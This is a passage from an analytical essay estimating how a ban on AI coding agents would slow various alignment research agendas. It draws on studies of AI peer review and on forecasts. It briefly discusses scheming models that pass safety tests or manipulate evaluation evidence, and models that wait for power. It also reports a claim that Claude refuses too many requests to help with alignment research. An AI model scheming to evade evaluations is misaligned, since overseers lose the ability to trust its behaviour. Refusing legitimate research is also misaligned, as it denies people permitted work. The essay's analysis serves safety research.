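Agents can also help people start more projects without helping them finish more. In the randomized trial behind Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents received two months of Claude Code. Over half a year, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* that the bottlenecks were writing and obtaining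 data.

This trial comes closer than most to comparing agents with assistants in research, because many people in the control group also used AI. For robustness checks, which test whether a result holds when the analysis changes, 39% of the scientists with Claude Code used AI, against 28% of the control group. The gap was nine percentage points for data cleaning and seven for analysis. The trial could easily have missed an effect on papers, because the groups differed so little in their use of AI and six months is a short time to finish a paper.

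### How well AI reviews papers

AI could relieve the shortage of readers if it reviewed papers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had various AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Language models found most of these errors from the papers alone, so a ban on agents would leave much of this help available.

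However, Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and a person would have to decide which ones were right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, or about nine and a half minutes per comment. At that rate, judging GPT-5.5's comments on one paper would take a full working day. They found that AI reviewers made more incorrect comments than the top-rated human reviewer, but the AI reviewers' correct comments were more often significant and well supported.

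Some improvements in AI reviewing don't require an agent. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares a single prompt with a system that keeps a running summary as it reads. The system found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but only slightly more of the errors in mathematical symbols (47.3% against 45.8%). Ordinary software could pass the summary from one step to the next without letting a model run code.

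People often view AI reviews favourably. The AI conference AAAI used a model with coding and web search tools to review its 2026 submissions in under a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences are weak evidence that the reviews were accurate, though, since people may like a convincing review that is wrong.

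AI reviews look weaker when judged by how well they predict acceptance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for 8,015 papers at another conference, ICLR 2026, human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI scores. Human scores may have done better partly because the people deciding on the papers could see them. The two kinds of review together reached an AUC of 0.884.

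Other checks require running the code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published code and data for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy doesn't necessarily change an article's conclusion. If a person had to spend two hours per article relaying commands and output, the same job would take almost four and a half working years.

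### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that more reviewing of this kind would make automated alignment research safe. Researchers can't deploy a powerful model in dangerous situations to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and judge how informative these are. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Later work can correct an error of judgment in most sciences, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous model before anybody notices the error.

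People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the judges miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and a large volume of research makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another. Eventually, the research may use arguments that no person can follow.

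Even if every paper is correct about its own uncertainty, people may combine the papers badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before any tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to

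$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The chance of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk. A safety assessment that treated the papers as independent would understate it by a factor of more than 90.

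The evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots is mixed. In the study of Nature-family papers, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their comments and pairs of human reviewers in only 3.1%. Litvak describes the errors that different models catch as only partly correlated, which is why combining the systems worked so well. But if the eleven systems and settings had missed errors independently, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that any of the 100 errors escaped them all. Seven did, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer, human or AI.

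Omissions are a serious risk in alignment research, where a paper might leave out the tests a safety method failed. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, and Gusev and Bernal Neira did this by having one company's agents check the other's work. A ban on agents would reduce the amount of research that people have to combine, but it wouldn't prevent correlated errors among researchers who all ask the same assistant what their results mean.

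### Evaluating the output or the process

One reply is that people can judge research by more than reading it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone could judge a string theory textbook by working through its arguments, or by looking at its authors' reputations and other experts' reviews. People usually combine the two. If a manager has good reason to think an employee isn't hiding bugs, a code review that catches only honest mistakes may be enough.

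Researchers could gather similar evidence about an AI system. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict its performance on problems they can't mark. They could also use interpretability tools to look for signs of deception. Carlsmith accepts that a scheming model could manipulate this evidence, but thinks the approach could be powerful for models that aren't scheming. He adds that the first goal is research as good as the best human work, which should be easier to evaluate than superhuman research.

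Bowkis and colleagues also consider generalization from easier tasks a leading option, but they see a gap in it. A model trained to predict the results of honesty tests may learn to do so well, but this won't help if the tests don't measure honesty. To confirm that its skill carries over, researchers would need to evaluate the harder task, which they couldn't do in the first place. Breaking the task into smaller pieces has a similar limit, because some pieces still require judgment, and methods such as debate don't provide a way to combine correlated evidence.

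Carlsmith's reply is stronger for individual experiments than for a final safety assessment, because a team can test an agent on many completed experiments with known answers but has no comparable set of safety assessments for superhuman models.

Looking directly at what an agent did also takes time. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) warns that the records of complex agents' reasoning and tool use are too long for people to review. Under a ban, researchers would run each step themselves and see more of the process, although they can still paste in code without reading it. Saving an agent's records and checking a random sample would take less work than running every step by hand, but could miss a rare error.

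### When review sets the pace

Checking results changes how much a ban on AI agents would slow research. In a hypothetical example, a researcher needs 5 hours to produce a result with agents and 15 hours with an assistant that only answers questions. The result counts only once the researcher has checked it.

| Assumption about checking | Hours per result with agents | Hours per result under the ban | Slowdown factor |
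|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| 10 hours with either tool | 5 + 10 = 15 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 1.67 |
| Agents' results are less familiar and take 16 hours | 5 + 16 = 21 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 1.19 |
| AI helps reliably, cutting checking to 3 hours with agents and 7 with an assistant | 5 + 3 = 8 | 15 + 7 = 22 | 2.75 |

If people have to do the checking, counting agents' results before they're checked greatly overstates the loss from a ban. Amdahl's law applies here too, because agents don't speed up review. If agents can also check results reliably, the loss is most of what that count suggests.

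In some organizations, different people produce and review the results. If the reviewers can check four results a week, and agents raise production from four to twelve, the team still gets four checked results, so a ban on agents would not reduce that number. But this count understates the value of agents if the reviewers can quickly pick the best four of the twelve, which depends on how well they can judge results without a full review.

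*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing AI-written code because agents can do every part of the job at lower cost. It predicts that otherwise the queue for human review will keep growing, and reviewers under time pressure will approve changes as a formality. Even if agents can review ordinary software alone, safety research is a harder case because a misleading result may not cause a visible problem.

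The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study consistently rejected papers written by AI agents, and the team suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use the reviews to train better agents, but this would also push agents towards errors that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer it tested can't be trusted on its own.

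### Ranges for writing and checking

The shares and speedups below are assumptions, because no study has timed all five kinds of work with an agent and with an answer-only assistant. The last row before the total takes into account the evidence on reviewing and the need to rerun code.

| Work | Assumed share of time without AI | Agents | Answer-only assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 20% | 2 to 4 | 1.5 to 3 |
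| Drafting | 25% | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Making figures | 10% | 3 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| Deciding what the results show | 20% | 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Checking | 25% | 1.2 to 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| **Writing and checking as a whole** | **100%** | **1.5 to 2.8** | **1.4 to 2.2** |

Writing up and checking results would take about 1.1 to 1.3 times as long under the ban, by the same comparison of ranges as for infrastructure. The ranges are for a fixed amount of writing and checking. If agents produce unfamiliar results that take people longer to check, as in the example where checking rises from 10 hours to 16, the ban would slow this work less than the ranges imply and could even save time.

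## Estimated slowdown for each research agenda

To estimate each agenda's slowdown from the speedups for the four components, we also need to know how the agenda's time divides among them, which nobody has measured. The closest published work is a forecast of which areas of AI research will be easiest to automate, which at least gives reasons to expect the agendas to differ.

### Wehner's forecast

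*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which research areas AI will first make ten times faster. The order matters because safety work falls behind if, for example, AI speeds up work on making models more capable two years earlier. Wehner, a governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who used to work on interpretability, posted the forecast on the EA Forum and LessWrong in January 2026.

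Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, from 1 to 10, where 10 means easiest to speed up. The table shows the four safety areas that match agendas discussed here. It also includes post-training, which Wehner counts as capabilities research but is the nearest match for alignment training.

| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Alignment theory | Scalable oversight | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Post-training |
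|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 7.62 | 5.00 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 7.56 | 6.75 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.12 | 7.00 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 1.38 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 7.38 |
| Short of labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 7.88 | 10.00 | 6.75 | 7.62 | 4.38 |
| Little risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
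| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.88 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 9.38 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.53** | **4.04** | **4.76** | **5.93** | **6.21** |

The ratings are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then rated the areas too, and Wehner's judgment counted for five eighths of each final rating. Wehner also set the weights by judgment. The safety areas averaged 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45, so Wehner expects most capabilities research to speed up first.

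Alignment theory's score in this table is too high for estimating the effect of a ban. It gets 25 of its 34.8 weighted points from needing almost no computing power, which shows that more labour would help but not that AI can supply it. Without that factor, theory would average 1.6, compared with 3.9 for scalable oversight, 4.6 for interpretability and 5.2 for evaluations.

One of several objections from commenters was that AI systems may not scheme at all, so a forecast should treat the two possibilities separately. Wehner agreed that a better model would do so, but had already halved the factor's weight and said that dropping it wouldn't change the conclusion. That is correct, since without it the averages would be 5.40 for safety and 6.34 for capabilities.

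The same commenter thought Wehner had underrated the advantage safety research gets from short tasks. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, anyone trying to improve them further has to run tests that last for weeks or find a quicker substitute. Safety researchers have the harder question of whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting for power. Giving it power to find out would be too dangerous, so they already rely on substitutes, many of them quick. On reflection, the commenter thought this was more a point about feedback than about task length.

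Another suggestion was to add a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. A thousand mediocre examples of a model inserting a backdoor are useful for testing a monitor, but mediocre ideas for pretraining aren't useful even in large numbers. Wehner liked the suggestion and thought it would also favour dangerous-capability evaluations. Another commenter doubted that capabilities research needs as little taste as the ratings imply, because so much followed from the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This objection could change how capabilities research compares with safety research, but not the order of the safety areas.

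The scores don't measure shares of time, so interpretability's 5.53 doesn't mean that execution takes 55% of an interpretability project. Two areas can get similar scores for opposite reasons. Improving pretraining algorithms scores 5.37, but it has clear feedback (7.50) and is very short of computing power (2.12), while interpretability has unclear feedback and needs much less computing power. The ratings also don't distinguish between kinds of AI help, so they can't show how much of that help would remain if researchers kept an assistant but lost their agents. They are still useful as one person's organized view of which agendas consist mostly of engineering.

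### Dividing up a typical project

The shares below are assumptions about how a typical project would divide its working time if nobody had AI. Some are based partly on evidence from earlier studies, but none of the numbers come from a study.

| Agenda | Experiments | Infrastructure | Theory and direction | Writing and checking | Execution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 55% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 |
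| Interpretability, toy models | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Evaluations | 40% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Interpretability, large models | 40% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Scalable oversight | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Alignment theory | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |

The execution share includes all infrastructure work and a quarter of writing and checking, which is roughly the time spent making figures and rerunning analyses. It includes all experiment time where results are easy to interpret, but only half for large-model interpretability and scalable oversight, because researchers there spend much of that time working out what their measurements mean. It excludes drafting text and writing out proofs, which are often execution too, because an assistant does them nearly as well as an agent.

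A typical **alignment training** project tries to make a model less sycophantic without making it worse at anything else. The team prepares training data, trains the model, scores it on benchmarks and tries again. Chen and colleagues had agents do this for ten failures, and their study is the main reason to give experiments more than half the time and direction only a tenth. But a real project involves more decisions than that study did. Chen and colleagues checked for damage to only three kinds of ability and didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Somebody preparing a model for release has to decide which other abilities to protect, and has to replace benchmarks as models outgrow them. An execution share of 0.65 would also be reasonable.

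The best guide for **interpretability** is *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, which forecasts that better agent tools would make work on toy models 3 to 5 times faster and work on real models 1.5 to 2 times faster. A typical toy-model project tests many variants of a training method on tiny networks and compares clear measurements. With an execution share of 0.75, and agents making execution 5 times faster and judgment 1.2 times faster, the project goes 2.8 times faster, slightly below the forecast range. A typical large-model project asks how a language model represents something like deception. With an execution share of 0.40 and the same speedups for execution and judgment, it goes 1.7 times faster, within the forecast range.

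These are only one researcher's forecasts. Braun at first thought that parameter decomposition was more conceptual than most safety research, and that other projects would therefore gain even more. Braun later withdrew some of that generalization, so this evidence is of little help with agendas other than interpretability.

A typical **evaluations** project chooses a behaviour, builds scenarios that might produce it, runs several models and reads a sample of transcripts. Wehner rated dangerous-capability evaluations 7.56 for engineering, the highest of the five safety areas, which is a reason to set the execution share above half. A quarter of the time goes to defining the behaviour, which is probably enough for testing whether a model can write malware but too little for testing deception. If defining deception took long enough to reduce the execution share to 0.40, a ban would slow a deception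 evaluation no more than it would slow large-model interpretability.

**Scalable oversight** varies even more. In a typical debate project, the team trains the debaters, finds a judge, and tests whether the judge gets more answers right. Africa describes debate as a hard reinforcement learning problem, in which each turn depends on the ones before and the reward is sparse and often wrong. The training environment takes a lot of infrastructure to build and maintain, and a disappointing result could be the fault of the judge, the training or the whole idea. But a weak-to-strong project has a single score to improve, so it looks more like alignment training, and its execution share could be 0.75. *Takes on automating alignment* recommends looking for alignment tasks with such a metric. If oversight researchers did this, the agenda would depend more on agents.

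A typical **alignment theory** project might define a hidden backdoor and then prove when a defender can detect it. It has no experiments. The researchers spend most of their time on the definition and the proof, and they spend more time reading and writing than empirical researchers do. The engineering rating of 1.50 supports a very low execution share. Some theory projects test their definitions on models, so an execution share of 0.20 would be reasonable for those.

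### Low, central and high cases

The central case applies the speedups from the earlier illustrative project to every agenda, so that only the execution share differs. They are 5 for execution with agents, 1.5 with an answer-only assistant, and 1.2 for judgment with either. For alignment training, this gives

$$S = \frac{0.75/1.5 + 0.25/1.2}{0.75/5 + 0.25/1.2} = \frac{0.708}{0.358} = 1.98.$$

In the low case, agents make execution 3 times faster and assistants make it 2 times faster. These speedups would suit projects made up of long programs that run correctly almost immediately. In the high case, agents make execution 8 times faster and assistants make it 1.3 times faster, which would suit short programs that need many attempts. The execution share is 0.10 lower in the low case and 0.10 higher in the high case, except for theory, where it ranges from 0.05 to 0.20.

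| Agenda | Low | Central | High | Check using the component ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 1.21 | **1.98** | 3.37 | 1.63 to 2.15 |
| Interpretability, toy models | 1.21 | **1.98** | 3.37 | 1.66 to 2.20 |
| Evaluations | 1.14 | **1.62** | 2.34 | 1.45 to 1.81 |
| Interpretability, large models | 1.07 | **1.32** | 1.67 | 1.20 to 1.58 |
| Scalable oversight | 1.07 | **1.32** | 1.67 | 1.20 to 1.55 |
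| Alignment theory | 1.01 | **1.06** | 1.19 | 1.07 to 1.22 |

In the central case, the ban would add about six months to an alignment training project that takes six months with agents, and less than two weeks to a theory project of the same length.

The last column comes from a separate calculation that applies the speedup ranges for experiments, infrastructure, theory and writing directly to the four shares, comparing ranges in the same way as for infrastructure. Large-model interpretability and scalable oversight get the ranges for slow experiments with unclear measurements. The results agree well with the central case, but both calculations use the same assumed shares, so the agreement isn't evidence that the shares are right. Only theory falls slightly outside the central case. Its component ranges allow for agents that run proof assistants and try out definitions on real models, which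 the central case does not include.

Evaluations and large-model interpretability have the same component shares, so their estimated slowdowns (1.62 and 1.32, respectively) differ only because evaluation results are easier to read. A ban would therefore slow an interpretability team more if the team found a clear measurement for large models.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. Each column is an execution share, so agendas with the same share use the same column. The first column applies to alignment training and toy-model interpretability, and the third to large-model interpretability and scalable oversight.

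| Input changed | Share 0.75 | Share 0.60 | Share 0.40 | Share 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution share, over the ranges above | 1.72 to 2.34 | 1.45 to 1.84 | 1.22 to 1.45 | 1.03 to 1.13 |
| Agents' speedup of execution, 3 to 8 | 1.55 to 2.34 | 1.38 to 1.80 | 1.21 to 1.39 | 1.04 to 1.07 |
| Assistants' speedup of execution, 2 down to 1.3 | 1.63 to 2.19 | 1.40 to 1.75 | 1.21 to 1.39 | 1.04 to 1.07 |
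| Agents' speedup of judgment, 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.98 to 2.24 | 1.62 to 1.90 | 1.32 to 1.60 | 1.06 to 1.32 |

For alignment training, toy-model interpretability and evaluations, the estimate depends most on how much agents speed up execution. For the other agendas, it depends most on whether agents improve judgment more than an assistant does. If being able to test ideas quickly sped up theorists' judgment by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.2, the ban would slow theory by 32% instead of 6%, even though almost none of the work is execution. There is hardly any evidence on how much agents speed up judgment. The TASTE study of safety proposals doesn't help, because its models could only read the proposals, not test them.

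How much agents speed up execution is uncertain, even on tasks with clear scores. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of progress in algorithmic optimization, including contests to train a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). AI contributed to both contests, but none of the records showed a clear change of pace like those in mathematics and software vulnerability discovery. METR found this puzzling because in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had advanced the state of the art on all five optimization problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little compute.

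Alignment training resembles these contests because people try variants and keep whatever scores best. If agents help with it less than the central case assumes, perhaps because people have already found the easy improvements, its slowdown factor could be closer to 1.55 than 1.98. But the records stop in August and leave out unpublished work inside companies, where METR later found faster progress.

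People's choice of tools is not much better evidence. According to OpenAI, its average engineer now produces 99% of output tokens with the agent Codex and 1% with ChatGPT. But if Codex uses 50 times as many tokens per job as ChatGPT, it handles only about two thirds of the jobs.

The order of the agendas is more certain than the size of their slowdown factors. If agents speed up execution more than judgment, and the speedups are the same for every agenda, a larger execution share always means a larger slowdown. Changing the speedups for all agendas together therefore doesn't change the order. The order also stays the same if teams can change their mix of work. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where execution and judgment can partly replace each other, the four factors become 2.47, 2.06, 1.62 and 1.13.

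The ranking could change if the estimates are off by different amounts for different agendas. Alignment training would fall below evaluations if its execution share is really 0.65 and that of evaluations is 0.70. It would also fall below evaluations if its researchers spend more time waiting. By Wehner's ratings, the shortage of computing power is much worse in post-training than in evaluations or interpretability. If a fifth of the time an alignment training project takes without AI were spent waiting for computation, with no other work to do, its slowdown factor would drop from 1.98 to 1.58, just under the 1.62 for evaluations.

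The four components leave out meetings and administration, which have the same effect as waiting. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes a typical day for the researcher Scott Emmons, who reads papers in the morning, meets collaborators, answers emails, attends a weekly lab meeting and then codes for perhaps a few hours before more administration. Every researcher does some of this work, so including it would lower all the factors but might not change their order.

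Theory is fairly certain to rank last, except that a group spending most of its time on computer-checked proofs could slow by a factor of about 1.5, which would put it above scalable oversight. The order in the middle of the ranking, below alignment training and toy-model interpretability, depends on the project. For example, a deception evaluation may slow down less than a weak-to-strong experiment, although evaluations as a whole rank above scalable oversight.

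All the factors also assume that a team still has people who can do the execution. In March, Africa advised against hiring or funding people primarily for specified technical work, on the grounds that AI would soon do nearly all of it. A team that followed this advice would slow down more under a ban than one that had kept its engineers, at least until it could hire some, though a lack of engineers would hardly affect alignment theorists.

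### When agendas depend on one another

The estimated slowdown for alignment theory may be low only because the calculation treats theory as separate from the other agendas. Theorists who want to know whether deceptive models recognize tests need someone to run the tests. If evaluations take 62% longer, some theoretical work will have to wait for the results.

Suppose theorists who have agents spend a fifth of a project's time waiting for results from an evaluations team. That part slows by a factor of 1.62 and the rest by 1.06, so the project slows by

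$$0.8 \times 1.06 + 0.2 \times 1.62 = 1.17.$$

Theory would slow as much as scalable oversight only if theorists spent about 46% of their time waiting for evaluations. That share seems high for a group proving theorems about backdoors, and a theorist with several open problems can work on another one while waiting. It is more plausible for a group trying to explain why today's models misbehave.

Empirical work also depends on theory. An evaluations team may have to wait for a good definition of deception, and a ban would barely delay the theorists working on one. If the team spends 30% of its time waiting for theorists when it has agents, its slowdown falls from 1.62 to 1.45. Africa gives a related reason why empirical work needs theory. It argues that Claude refuses too many requests to help with alignment research, and takes this as a hint of blind spots that researchers would miss if they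 pursued only empirical targets.

Mutual dependence therefore makes the agendas' slowdowns more similar, but it reverses the ranking of theory and evaluations only if each spends more than half its time waiting for the other. Over several years the effect could be larger, because theorists may spend a year on the wrong problem if nobody has tested their theory. The slowdown factor for a single project doesn't capture that loss.

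Theory could also come to depend on its own experiments. Africa hopes for tools that would quickly turn definitions into predictions. If such tools raised theory's execution share from 0.10 to 0.40, its slowdown factor would rise to 1.32, even if theorists never had to wait for other teams.

### Institutional barriers and unsafe tests

Some researchers think the main obstacles to alignment research lie outside execution and judgment. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research, which holds that AI's capabilities limit alignment research, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters infer from that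 version that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar argument about science in general. As machine reasoning becomes plentiful, the pace of research depends on who allocates computing power, who reviews the results and who has the authority to act on them. A laboratory could use millions of hours of agents' work and make little progress if it can't absorb what they produce. The bottleneck can differ even between programmes in the same laboratory.

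If these arguments are right, a ban would cost less than the table suggests. Let $b$ be the fraction of a project's present time that goes to institutional delays, such as waiting for approval to train a model, and suppose the ban doesn't change those delays. The slowdown factor becomes

$$S' = b + (1-b)\,S.$$

With $b = 0.5$ for every agenda, the central factors fall to 1.49 for alignment training and toy-model interpretability, 1.31 for evaluations, 1.16 for large-model interpretability and scalable oversight, and 1.03 for theory. The order stays the same because every agenda has the same delay.

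In practice, institutional delays probably differ between agendas. Two people can write a theory paper without anybody's permission, and small interpretability experiments run on open models. Changing how a commercial model behaves requires a lot of computing power and the agreement of the team releasing it. If institutional delays took 37% of the time in alignment training and none in evaluations, the two agendas would slow equally. At 67%, alignment training would slow no more than scalable oversight does without any delays. But evaluators outside the companies also have to wait for access to unreleased models, so the difference is unlikely to be that large. Toy-model interpretability is the strongest candidate for the largest slowdown, because it has the same execution share as alignment training and much shorter institutional delays.

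Neither source measures institutional delay, and the argument about institutions is stronger for adopting research than for doing it. Chen and colleagues' agents finished their searches within two days without anyone approving each attempt, but a company might then take months to adopt the best method. A ban would therefore greatly delay the result, but might barely delay the resulting change to a released model.

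Delays matter more if the critical period is as short as forecast. Under the ban, a six-month evaluations project would take nearly ten months in the central case, so it could miss a six-month critical period. A theory project of the same length would miss it by less than two weeks. A company whose approvals took a year would miss it with or without agents.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment researchers may also be limited by a lack of feedback that is both safe and direct. A company training an AI to make money can start with a virtual trading account and move on to a real one, taking more risk for better information. Alignment has no gradual path like this to its final test, so researchers have to use safer substitutes, which have the weaknesses that Bowkis and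 colleagues describe.

An agent can run the substitute tests faster than a person with an assistant, but it can't make the final test safe. So a slowdown factor of 1.98 for alignment training means the team takes about twice as long to improve its scores, but the time needed to find out whether a much more capable model is safe may not double, because some of that evidence may be unavailable however quickly anyone works. How much this matters depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to more capable ones, which the note treats as an open disagreement. The question affects alignment training and evaluations more than theory, since theorists can at least try to prove things about systems that don't exist yet.
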